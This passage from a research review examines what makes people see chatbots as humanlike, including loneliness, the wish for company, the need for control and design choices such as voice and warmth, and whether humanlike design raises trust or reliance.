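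In the third experiment, Dang and Liu tried to change participants' interest directly. They had some participants agree with statements about wanting to interact with robots and others disagree, then gave them false feedback that their interest was high or low. Those who came to see themselves as interested attributed more human qualities to both robots, though no participant in any of the experiments met one. They may have been trying to be consistent, since someone who has just agreed that robots would be good company might feel odd calling them mindless.

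These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bartz and colleagues, who found that thinking of a loved one reduced anthropomorphism. People may approach gadgets and robots for different reasons. Few people would choose a hugging pillow over a friend, so perhaps it seems humanlike only to those who lack physical affection. A robot that can respond may also interest sociable people, much as a new colleague would. Feeling connected could then make people less likely to look for substitutes but more curious about new social partners. The two studies also differed in their comparison groups and countries, and either result could be due to chance.

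If this explanation is right, chatbots could appeal to both lonely and sociable people. A lonely person might want a substitute for company, while a sociable person might enjoy the conversation itself. Both could come to see the chatbot as humanlike, and a study comparing lonely people with everyone else would then find no difference.

### Lacking company and wanting it

A newer proposal is that wanting company matters, rather than lacking it. Testing this requires separating four things that studies often treat as one. The sample items below come from questionnaires used by Guingrich and Graziano and in Greenwood and Shang's *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (2026).

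| Concept | What it is | How researchers measure or produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic loneliness | A lasting sense that one's relationships fall short | Items such as "I am no longer close to anyone" |
| Induced loneliness | A brief feeling of disconnection created in an experiment | False forecasts, sad film clips, memories of being left out |
| Attachment anxiety | A lasting fear of rejection combined with a strong wish for closeness | Items such as "I often worry that other people do not really love me" |
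| Desire to connect | A current wish for company, support or conversation | Items such as "I want or need company right now" |

Suppose Victor has been lonely since his wife died ten years ago and no longer expects much from other people. His neighbor Ana has plenty of friends, but she has had a terrible day and badly wants someone to talk to. Victor would score higher on a loneliness questionnaire, and Ana would score higher on a questionnaire about the desire to connect. If the proposal is right that this desire matters more than loneliness, Ana is more likely to see a chatbot as humanlike tonight.

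The proposal departs less from the original theory than it may seem. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that loneliness makes people look for social contact just as hunger makes them look for food. Loneliness also involves some desire by definition. As *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (2026) notes, it is more than a lack of social contact, so someone who is content alone isn't lonely.

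But loneliness can also make people avoid others. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) notes that loneliness is associated with distrust, withdrawal and watchfulness for social threats. Guingrich and Graziano argue that people who have been lonely for a long time may therefore be less motivated to connect with anyone, and so less likely to anthropomorphize. If some lonely people seek contact and others avoid it, the two effects could cancel out, leaving almost no overall correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism.

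An experiment on faces offers some support for the role of desire. Powers et al. (2014), in *Social connection modulates perceptions of animacy*, showed people images that blended dolls' faces with human ones and asked which looked alive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Faces Are More Likely to Seem Alive*, people with a stronger desire for social connection needed fewer human features to judge a face alive. In a second study, students who received a false forecast of a lonely future also needed fewer. One advantage of this task is that it doesn't ask people whether clocks have free will. But a lonely forecast could increase both the sense of lacking company and the wish for it, so the second study can't separate the two. Judging whether a blended face is alive is also quite different from judging whether a program has feelings.

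Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, provide some evidence against the proposal. They used a questionnaire to ask Chinese adults how they see things now and how they saw their toys as children. Among 217 adults, loneliness correlated at 0.22 with present anthropomorphism and hardly at all with childhood anthropomorphism. In another group of 214, fear of criticism and rejection predicted present anthropomorphism, but neither the need to belong nor a preference for other people's company did.

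The wording of the items helps explain this. The items about the present describe devices or the weather as working against the person, such as a printer that seems "deliberately awkward". If loneliness makes people watchful for threats, we would expect lonely people to agree with these items. The items about childhood describe looking after toys so that they wouldn't feel lonely, and a preference for company predicted agreement with them fairly strongly. So fear of threats and desire for company may both lead people to see minds in things, but different kinds of minds. Attachment anxiety combines the two, which could be why it was a stronger predictor than loneliness in the study by Bartz and colleagues.

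### Evidence from chatbots and other talking machines

Studies of social robots and voice assistants also give mixed results. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites one study in which loneliness increased anthropomorphism of social robots and another in which loneliness decreased it. *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (2021) reports on older people who lived alone and used Amazon's Alexa voice assistant for eight weeks. Those who were lonelier at the start greeted the device more often, but they were not significantly more polite to it and did not make comments or ask questions significantly more often. The study had fewer than 20 participants, and people can greet a device without believing that it has a mind.

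In the most direct comparison for chatbots, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Among the 78 people who finished the study in the Replika group, anthropomorphism correlated at 0.03 with loneliness at the start and 0.40 with desire to connect, as the newer proposal predicts. Because assignment was random, the result can't be explained by lonely people being more likely to download a companion app. But the researchers didn't change anyone's desire to connect, so something else about the people who wanted company could have produced its correlation with anthropomorphism.

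The researchers tested whether the link remained alongside other predictors by putting 29 characteristics measured on the first day into two statistical models. The first kept 20 and explained 75% of the variation in anthropomorphism, but with only 78 people, much of that probably comes from fitting noise. The second used LASSO, which reduces this problem by shrinking weak predictors toward zero. It kept six predictors and explained 35%.

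Desire to connect was the only predictor unrelated to AI that appeared in both models, and Guingrich and Graziano take this as a sign of its importance. However, its coefficient in the LASSO model was 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a positive personal attitude toward AI and 0.11 for believing that AI has agency. People's existing opinions about AI therefore predicted how humanlike Replika would seem to them better than their desire for company did. This may be partly because the two overlap, since someone who wants company may also like the idea of getting it from a machine.

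Greenwood and Shang measured loneliness and attachment anxiety in 361 American chatbot users, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Neither trait predicted how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them. Both traits weakly predicted finding chatbots easier to deal with than people, with correlations of 0.11 for loneliness and 0.15 for attachment anxiety, or about 1% and 2% of the variation. The link with loneliness seemed to exist only in the younger group, but the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

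The survey didn't ask whether chatbots seem humanlike, and people who find them easy to talk to might see them as less humanlike. A young woman who fears rejection may tell a chatbot things she would never tell a friend, because she thinks nobody is there to judge her. Guingrich and Graziano measured anthropomorphism but not attachment anxiety, so neither study can show whether attachment anxiety predicts anthropomorphism of a chatbot better than a passing wish for company does.

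On this evidence, loneliness barely predicts whether someone sees a chatbot as humanlike. Wanting company at the moment probably predicts it better, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one group of 78 people using one app.

### Neuroticism and other traits

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether 29 characteristics predicted how much people anthropomorphized Replika. Neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and unstable moods, was not a significant predictor in either of their models, though its resemblance to attachment anxiety made it a plausible one. In the first model, people who were less extraverted, had lower self-esteem or felt less socially competent anthropomorphized Replika more, but none of these links held in the second. The first model also linked better social health to more anthropomorphism, which would fit Dang and Liu's results, but the second did not.

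Neuroticism may matter more for how attached people feel. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, describes a survey by Yingjia Huang and Jianfeng Lan of 103 people who used Chinese companion apps. Users high in neuroticism or openness felt closer to their chatbots, although closeness was fairly low on average. The researchers also interviewed eight users who felt especially close to their chatbots, and these users often attributed feelings to a chatbot while knowing that it wasn't conscious. The survey measured trust, attachment and habit, not whether users believed the chatbot had a mind. Because everyone answered only once, it also can't show whether neurotic people seek out chatbots or like them more once they have them.

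Autistic traits have a clearer link to anthropomorphism, at least outside chatbots. Gao and colleagues studied 685 adults and found that those with more autistic traits were more likely to see intentions in devices and the weather, with a correlation of 0.27. Among the 254 who also completed a more reliable questionnaire, the correlation was 0.46. Loneliness accounted for some of the link, but most of it remained after the researchers adjusted for loneliness and the number of people each participant saw regularly. They found no such correlation among 145 adolescents. The participants came from the general population, so the results may not apply to people with an autism diagnosis. Seeing intentions in a device also may not mean that a person sees a chatbot as humanlike.

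## Does a need for control or understanding play a part?

According to the three-factor theory, a separate motive from the desire for company can also lead people to anthropomorphize: effectance motivation, the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. In Chicago Booth's article, Nicholas Epley illustrates it with a car. A driver whose car starts in the morning has nothing to work out and gets on with the day, but if it doesn't start, the driver gets angry at it as though it had a mind.

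Chatbots also misbehave in ways their users can't explain. Experiments with marbles, dogs, gadgets and robots mostly support the theory, but very few researchers have tested it on chatbots.

### How a mind could explain a machine

Suppose a chatbot writes a complaint letter for a tenant on Monday and refuses to write a similar one on Tuesday. The cause may be chance or a small difference in wording, and the tenant can't see either. Waytz describes three ways that attributing intentions to such a machine could help someone make sense of it.

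One is pattern completion, which means connecting events into a coherent story whether or not they are related. The tenant may remember criticizing Monday's letter and conclude that the chatbot took offense. Waytz cites experiments by Whitson and Galinsky (2008), who made some participants feel a loss of control by giving them random feedback on a task or having them write about a time they lacked control. These participants were more likely than others to see stable patterns in the stock market and objects in images of fuzzy dots.

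Another reason to anthropomorphize is to seek information, since knowing what someone wants helps to predict what they will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people can treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A tenant who decides that a chatbot is afraid of upsetting the landlord can try asking for a politer letter, and this might work even though the chatbot fears nothing.

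People can also use their own mind, the one they know best, as a model for something unfamiliar. The tenant might think, "I'd refuse too if someone had been rude about my work."

Anthropomorphizing things seems to make people feel that they understand them better. In a study by Waytz and colleagues (2010), participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively. Afterwards they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. The study measured only people's own sense of how well they could predict the robot, and Waytz leaves open whether the improvement is real or an illusion.

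### Unpredictable things

Need for control, loss of control and unpredictability are easy to confuse. An airline passenger might plan every trip to the minute because she has a lasting desire for control. If the airline cancels her flight, she also temporarily loses control of her trip. If the airline's chatbot then gives her a different answer about refunds each time she asks, the chatbot is unpredictable. Something can also be predictable without being controllable, like a punctual train.

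Most of the experiments in Waytz's chapter concern unpredictability. In one by Epley and colleagues (2008), people watched a video of two dogs and rated the one that moved less predictably as more humanlike. Eyssel and colleagues (2011) found that people led to expect an interaction with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphized it more than those who expected a predictable robot or no interaction.

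Waytz and colleagues (2010) ran the most extensive tests. In their first study, people who reported more frequent computer malfunctions attributed more of a mind to their computers. But people who already thought of their computer as a stubborn character may have remembered its failures better. Three further studies avoided this problem by comparing predictable gadgets and robots with unpredictable ones. In all three, participants attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones.

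People also say "it has a mind of its own" when they mean that a device is unreliable, so participants may have given high ratings to describe how a gadget behaves, not because they believed it had a mind. However, the researchers also found more activity in brain regions associated with thinking about minds when people judged the unpredictable gadgets and robots. That makes it less likely that participants were only using a figure of speech, but it doesn't show that any of them sincerely believed a gadget could think.

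Another objection is that unpredictability could make a robot seem humanlike even to an observer who has no motive to predict what it will do next. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes an "autonomy hypothesis", in which a robot that moves unpredictably seems to be acting on its own. Because autonomy is a human characteristic, people may then attribute other human characteristics to the robot.

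Another of the 2010 studies provides the best evidence that the motive matters. All participants watched videos of the same robot, but some, chosen at random, were paid for predicting its behavior, and they anthropomorphized it more. The payment changed how much they wanted to predict the robot, but it may also have made them watch more closely, so the study can't completely separate motivation from attention.

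Waytz helped develop the theory, and his chapter gives the direction of these effects but not their size. His group also worked on the 2008 loneliness studies, whose correlation with gadget ratings did not hold up in a much larger sample. The experiments on unpredictability are more convincing, because several used random assignment or compared predictable and unpredictable versions directly, and a separate team found a similar result with a robot. But most of these experiments studied things that, unlike chatbots, cannot talk.

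### Wanting control and losing it

There is less evidence about people who always want control. In the dog study, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about desire for control anthropomorphized both dogs more. If they were trying to explain puzzling behavior, we might expect this difference mainly for the unpredictable dog. Perhaps they want to explain even a calm dog's behavior, or perhaps they differ in some other way that makes them quicker to see human qualities in animals.

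The closest experiment on temporary loss of control is Barrett and Johnson (2003), in which some participants operated an electromagnet that moved a set of marbles and others had no control over it. Participants without control described the marbles as having intentions significantly more often than those with control, who rarely did. But people who operate the magnet can also predict how the marbles will move, and they know what is moving them. Adding a third group that couldn't operate the magnet but was warned before each movement would help to show whether prediction alone is enough to make people attribute intentions less often.

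Bad outcomes may also lead people to anthropomorphize. Waytz describes experiments by Morewedge (2009) in which people played games for money against an unknown opponent. When they lost money or received an unfair share, they were more likely to think their opponent was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. Waytz's explanation is that people feel more need to explain bad outcomes than good ones. This complicates the gadget studies, since unpredictable gadgets are usually also annoying, and people may be looking for someone to blame.

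In the Registered Report on loneliness, Chambers notes that people who saw gadgets as more controllable anthropomorphized them less. This fits the theory and comes from a large sample, but it is only a correlation. Believing that an alarm clock has intentions could give someone good reason to doubt that they can control it, so the anthropomorphism could come first. Participants were also asked about control, so the result doesn't show that unpredictability has the same effect.

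Even if the theory is right, cause may run in both directions. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out that people tend to anthropomorphize unpredictable things, which then makes those things seem more predictable. This would make the effect hard to find in a survey of experienced chatbot users. For example, a man who is confused by his chatbot may decide that it is moody and later feel that he understands it. He would then report high anthropomorphism and little confusion, even though confusion led him to anthropomorphize the chatbot.

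### Chatbots are fluent but erratic

LLM chatbots are unpredictable partly by design. The model usually picks each word with some element of chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Unlike alarm clocks, though, chatbots also produce fluent language, which matters for the theory. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that coherent, responsive language has a mind behind it, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. If fluent language is enough to give that impression, a chatbot doesn't need to be unpredictable to seem humanlike.

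Erratic behavior could make a chatbot seem less human rather than more. An alarm clock that rolls off in a random direction doesn't act as people expect a machine to, but a chatbot that contradicts what it wrote a minute earlier doesn't act as they expect a person to. Small variations, such as a new joke or a different greeting, might make a chatbot seem spontaneous, while flat contradictions might remind users that they are dealing with software.

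Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability, and Anthropomorphization*, predicted that a model would seem less humanlike if people saw how its answers to the same question vary, the reverse of what the gadget studies suggest. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, and gave each person one question. Each participant saw a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with the similarities highlighted in color. The researchers told them to imagine they had asked the same question ten separate times. One question was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother, and GPT-4 sometimes named the wrong woman.

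The study found no statistically significant differences in how humanlike the model seemed or how much people trusted it. With 19 participants, it could have detected only a fairly large effect in either direction. Seeing ten answers side by side is also very different from an ordinary conversation, so it may not feel like dealing with an erratic chatbot. Because no human writes ten answers at once, the layout itself could make the system seem mechanical.

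A larger experiment offers a less direct test. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people interacted with chatbots that varied in warmth, empathy and competence, which included coherence. Competence did not significantly predict how humanlike the chatbots seemed. If erratic behavior strongly increased anthropomorphism, we might expect the less competent chatbots to have seemed more humanlike. But an incompetent chatbot can still be predictable, for instance if it gives the same useless answer every time.

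In a conference abstract, *Into the Mind of AI*, Stojnšek (2025) proposed an experiment to test directly whether a chatbot's predictability and its users' loneliness affect how much they anthropomorphize it, but she reported no results. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) lists effectance motivation, the need for control or understanding, among the ideas that researchers commonly use to explain why people anthropomorphize LLMs, though they mostly borrow it from research on other things.

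Any effect of unpredictability may also be strongest among new users. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, suggest that people attribute more human qualities to robots that are new to them, and fewer once they understand how the robots work. The same could happen with chatbots, although the ten-country study found no such difference between heavy and light users of AI.

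### The wish to predict and control a chatbot

At least one study, *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), has measured effectance motivation toward chatbots themselves. It asked 162 people how much they wanted to understand, predict and control a chatbot's behavior, make sure it followed instructions, and know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. These desires were generally strong, averaging 5.61 on a seven-point scale.

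The participants then read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. In one, the chatbot cited an article that didn't exist. Participants chose one apology from each pair they were shown. The options were a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that focused on the trouble caused, and one that explained the error. For the invented article, the explanation was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them.

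People with a stronger wish to predict and control chatbots were more likely to choose the explanatory apology. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds by about 22%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 55%. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.013), because the researchers tested eight characteristics against each of three kinds of apology. With 24 tests, about one would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

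If the result is real, it suggests that wanting to understand chatbots need not lead people to see a mind in them. A mechanical explanation may satisfy them just as well, though few people have one when a car won't start. The same participants averaged only 2.39 out of seven on a scale of how far they thought chatbots have intentions, free will, consciousness, emotions and similar qualities. But two averages can't show whether the people who most wanted control also anthropomorphized most. Ashktorab and colleagues used both scores to predict which apologies people preferred, and did not use either score to predict the other.

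No study appears to have tested whether a need for control predicts harmful reliance on chatbots. The apology study measured preferences about someone else's conversation, not whether participants followed wrong advice, changed their views or became emotionally dependent. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants*, a study of voice assistants, comes somewhat closer to measuring behavior. It treats people's confidence in using an assistant as a sign that they have satisfied their effectance motivation, and relates that confidence to trying new uses, which isn't harmful in itself.

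A need for control could plausibly either reduce overreliance or increase it. People who want control may check a chatbot's answers more carefully. But if they explain its behavior by attributing intentions to it, they may think they understand it better than they do. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people expect its trends to continue. Someone who attributes a run of correct answers to a careful, knowledgeable mind might similarly expect the next answer to be correct.

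If a need for control does lead to harm, overreliance seems more likely than emotional dependence. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* reports four experiments in which Americans judged other groups, including the Chinese and Iranians. Participants who wanted to predict a group's actions paid more attention to its capacity to plan and think, relative to its capacity to feel, than those who wanted to affiliate with it. These judgements may be a poor guide to how people judge chatbots, but if the pattern carries over, users who mainly want to predict a chatbot's behaviour should be more inclined to credit it with intelligence than with affection.

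## Which features make a chatbot seem humanlike, and do they raise trust?

A company can do little about its users' loneliness, attachment anxiety or need for control, but it can choose its chatbot's name, tone and manners. Critics fear that humanlike choices lead people to trust chatbots too much. This can happen only if the choices make a chatbot seem more humanlike and that impression raises trust. Several experiments support the first condition, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

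### The six-country experiment

The largest test of both steps is the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who also ran the ten-country comparison. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each participant chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o, knowing it was an LLM.

The chatbot versions differed in two sets of features, one related to presentation and the other to sociability. The researchers chose the features partly from what participants in the first study said they had noticed.

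| Bundle | Humanlike version | Machine-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | A human emoji, a local first name, slang and emojis, replies of varying speed and length | A robot emoji, a neutral tone, fast and consistent replies |
| Sociability | Warmth and empathy, follow-up questions, a personality that adapts to the user's style | A factual tone focused on the task |

Each participant got both humanlike bundles, only one, or neither. Asked about leftover rice, the most machine-like version might instantly list three recipes. The most humanlike version, called Alex in English, might pause, suggest fried rice, add a smiling emoji, and ask who usually cooks at home.

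This 2 × 2 design shows what each bundle does alone and whether the two reinforce each other, but it can't separate the effects of the features within a bundle. If Alex seems more humanlike, the reason could be the name, the slang or the uneven response speed.

### Effects on humanlike ratings

Participants who got both the presentation and sociability bundles rated the chatbot 0.386 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than those who got neither. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.52, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Presentation alone raised ratings by 0.204 and sociability alone by 0.181. These add up to almost exactly the combined effect, so the bundles don't seem to reinforce each other.

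An increase of 0.386 is modest compared with the 0.69 gap between countries with high and low ratings in the ten-country study. One likely reason for the small increase is that all four versions ran on GPT-4o, which has strong social skills by default. Even the machine-like version could converse fluently in the user's own language, so the experiment compared a humanlike chatbot with a slightly less humanlike one.

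A name and a warm manner made the chatbot seem more like a person, raising its ratings on seven of the ten attributes. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not rise. Intelligence ratings may have had little room to rise, since 90% of participants in the first study had already rated the chatbot as intelligent. A few minutes of use may also be too short to change anyone's mind about consciousness, and a month of regular use would be a better test.

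The version with both bundles significantly raised humanlike ratings in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries".

The design may also have had an effect in the other three countries, where the difference was not statistically significant. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The overall effect was probably about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by how much ratings varied in the first study. If the true effect were that size everywhere, each country would have roughly a 60% chance of reaching significance, so we would expect three or four of the six to reach it, and three did. The results therefore fit an identical effect in all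 six countries about as well as they fit real differences between them.

### The trust game

To measure trust through behavior, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot for points that converted into money. Each participant started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot could return some of it or nothing. For example, if a participant sends 60 points, they keep 40 and the chatbot receives 180. If it returns 90, the participant finishes with 130 points, but if it returns nothing, they finish with 40. Sending more points therefore indicates more trust that the chatbot will share.

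Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations.

Since a study can miss a real effect, the researchers also used equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a chosen size or larger. They chose 0.20 standard deviations, the smallest difference they would care about, and the data ruled out a difference that large in either direction for all the versions. If the amounts people sent had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, this would rule out an average difference of 6 points or more.

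This is strong evidence that the humanlike features did not change how people played the game. But the game measures only one kind of trust. The researchers told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximize its own points, which is a good reason to send it nothing, even if it had been charming. Someone might also trust a chatbot's answer about a medicine while doubting that it would share money. The game would not measure that first kind of trust, which is the kind that leads to overreliance.

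The questionnaire partly covers this gap, because participants reported whether they trusted the chatbot's information to be correct. Overall, self-reported trust didn't rise significantly either. However, the chatbot had been making small talk about subjects such as food, so participants had little information from it to believe or doubt.

### Longer chats, and different reactions in Brazil and Japan

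Humanlike design did lead participants to write more. Those who got both bundles sent about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages than those who got neither. The chatbot wrote more too, although nobody had instructed it to, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that each side encouraged the other. A simpler explanation may also be that the sociable version asked follow-up questions, which people tend to answer. More messages don't necessarily mean participants felt more attached to the chatbot.

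Brazilians responded to humanlike design by writing more, being more willing to use the chatbot again, seeing it more as a potential friend and reporting more trust in it, much as critics of such design would predict. But when the chatbot had the humanlike presentation without the sociability, Japanese participants were less willing to use it again, saw it less as a friend and reported less trust.

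That version combined slang and emojis with a factual manner, which may seem odd anywhere. It may seem especially odd in Japanese, where grammar marks politeness and casual speech from a stranger can sound rude. If so, the Japanese result reflects an ill-judged tone, and a politer humanlike chatbot might not have had the same effect.

Both results may also be partly due to chance. The researchers compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five would be statistically significant even if the design had no effect. The outcomes also overlap, since a person who likes a chatbot will probably want to use it again, trust it and see it as a friend. Four positive results in Brazil are therefore weaker evidence than if each came from a separate group of people. The researchers present the country results as exploratory, but they also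 conclude from them that the risks of humanlike design depend on culture. That may be true, but testing it would require a larger study within each country.

The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance but never registered it because of an upload problem. They excluded 1,212 people, about a third of participants, for inattention or poor-quality responses. At the time of the study, all four researchers worked at Google Research, whose parent company sells chatbots. None of this gives much reason to doubt the trust game result, which comes from a simple comparison of large groups. The bigger limitation is that participants had only short, trivial text conversations with one model from 2024. The researchers warn that people seeking medical advice, financial guidance or support in a crisis may respond differently.

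### Warmth, empathy and competence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people trust a chatbot when it seems capable and likely to share their goals, and humanlike design changed neither impression. Kadambi and colleagues tested competence directly by having 58 people talk to chatbots with all nine combinations of low, medium or high warmth and competence. Another 57 people talked to chatbots that varied in cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). The table gives the change in ratings, on seven-point scales, from the lowest level of each quality to the highest.

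| Quality | Change in humanlike rating | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Competence had by far the strongest influence on trust but no clear effect on how humanlike a chatbot seemed. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more humanlike without making people trust it more. Cognitive empathy made it seem more humanlike and also raised trust, perhaps because understanding the user is a kind of competence.

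Warmth increased trust here, but all of the detectable gain came between low and medium warmth. An ordinary chatbot may already be warm enough that making it friendlier would add little trust, though making it cold would lose some. This could explain the apparent conflict with the six-country experiment if even the factual version of GPT-4o was reasonably polite.

The two studies also measured trust differently. Kadambi and colleagues asked for ratings, and each participant rated all nine combinations. Someone who talks to a cold chatbot and then a warm one will notice the contrast and may guess what the researchers expect. Most participants were students, with an average age of about 21.

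Making a chatbot more humanlike can reduce trust. A review of 440 experiments with more than 76,000 people, described in Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, found that consumers trust AI that feels like a helpful assistant but not AI that seems awkwardly human. The experiments span two decades, so many involved much cruder systems than today's chatbots.

Humanlike design doesn't always increase anthropomorphism. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of chatbots' companionship behaviors, claims about the chatbot's relationship with the user made it seem less likable, less trustworthy and less humanlike. Women gave companion chatbots lower ratings on all of these measures, while men's ratings showed no significant change. A company might have a chatbot write "we've become so close" because a friend would, but someone who started using it five minutes ago may find this false.

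### Voice

The six-country experiment used only text. Cohn's 2024 experiment also tested a voice, one of the most obvious humanlike features a chatbot can have. In it, 2,165 Americans saw prewritten answers to 20 questions, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read each answer aloud.

The voice made the system seem more humanlike, though by less than one point on a score out of 25. Participants who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, even though the text was the same. This effect was stronger for general health questions than for questions about medication and careers.

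People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, but they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall or think it less risky to rely on the answers, and they were no less likely to say they would check them elsewhere. The higher accuracy ratings weren't mistakes, because the answers were accurate. The experiment would have tested overreliance better if some had been wrong. The voice group also received every answer both in writing and aloud, and the repetition may have made the answers more convincing.

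In the same experiment, people who rated the system as more humanlike also rated it as much more trustworthy, and the link was very strong statistically. A survey would have shown only this correlation, which can be misleading. When the researchers made the system seem more humanlike by adding a voice, its overall trustworthiness rating didn't rise. The correlation may exist partly because the humanlike score included a rating of competence, which overlaps with trust. Some people may also give high ratings to everything. However, the voice raised the humanlike score so little that even a real causal link would have raised trust only slightly, and the study might have missed so small an effect.

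Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report the same effects of voice among 1,530 people, with no sign that the effects differed between generations. Many of these people probably took part in the earlier experiment, so this doesn't count as an independent replication. Older research reviewed in *Disclosure By Design* (2026) provides better support. In that research, synthetic speech gave people a stronger impression of a person than text did, even when they knew the system was artificial.

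A more humanlike medium doesn't necessarily make people open up more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomized trial, compared text chat with two voice modes, one neutral and one emotionally engaging. Participants who used text had more emotional conversations and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers suggest that people who type can imagine the voice or personality they find most comfortable. People may also be reluctant to discuss a breakup aloud when a roommate could hear.

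Voice could also lead to misplaced trust for reasons that have little to do with seeming human. *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people worked with AI on tasks with strict rules. Those who used voice produced worse results and showed some tendency toward a wider gap between how much they trusted the AI and how much it deserved. Shi and Xue argue that because talking is so easy, people skip the careful thinking that typing would force. If they are right, a robotic voice might cause the same problem as a humanlike one.

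### The word "I" and other references to the self

In Cohn's experiment, a system that called itself "I" seemed no more humanlike, and no more trustworthy overall, than one that called itself "the system". But when the system used "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, and its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" may suggest an expert on medicines but only an opinion on careers. Each topic had only four questions, though, so the wording of one or two answers could explain these differences.

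In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), first-person pronouns were far more common in GPT-4o's replies than other signs of personhood, so removing "I" would be a very visible change. With these pronouns counted separately, the most common type of humanlike behavior was relationship building, followed by references to internal states such as feelings. A chatbot could do a good deal of both without using "I".

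A chatbot's references to itself may matter more when they go beyond a pronoun. In *The Role Of Self-Referential Social Cues and Small Talk*, Meywirth (2026) tested a chatbot that coached people on changing their habits. It seemed more humanlike when it referred to itself, and people who saw it as more humanlike trusted it more. Combining these references with small talk could backfire. Meywirth suggests this may be a text version of the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at something almost but not quite human.

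This study tested only the first step of the critics' argument experimentally. The researcher controlled which chatbots referred to themselves, but not how humanlike each one seemed to participants. Those who trusted the coach for other reasons, such as its good advice, may also have come to see it as more humanlike. The link between anthropomorphism and trust is therefore a correlation, as it is in Cohn's data.

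### Changing beliefs without changing the chatbot

A better test of the second step would change people's beliefs about a chatbot but not its answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. In its first experiment, 470 Americans watched a video presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and differed in one section.

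People who watched the companion video attributed more thinking to LLMs than everyone else did (5.00 against 4.47 out of seven) and more emotion (2.15 against 1.62), but no more bodily states such as hunger. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. Viewers also rated LLMs as somewhat more humanlike (2.62 against 2.15).

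But they did not trust LLMs more. Trust in what LLMs write was lowest in the companion group, which anthropomorphized LLMs most, at 4.31, and highest in the group that watched the tool video, at 4.77. The other two groups fell in between, so it isn't clear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) also found that people were generally no more likely to trust a product when its description used humanlike language. The type of product seemed to matter more.

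Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos affect behavior. They recruited 604 new participants and showed each person one of the three videos or no video. Everyone answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half also contradicted themselves, for example by beginning with "yes" and later saying that scuba diving in the area "has been completely banned".

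The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs, but it barely changed how often they gave the same answer as Theta. Agreement was 76.6% in the companion group, 75.8% among people who watched no video, 75.1% in the machine group and 74.4% in the tool group. These differences were not statistically significant.

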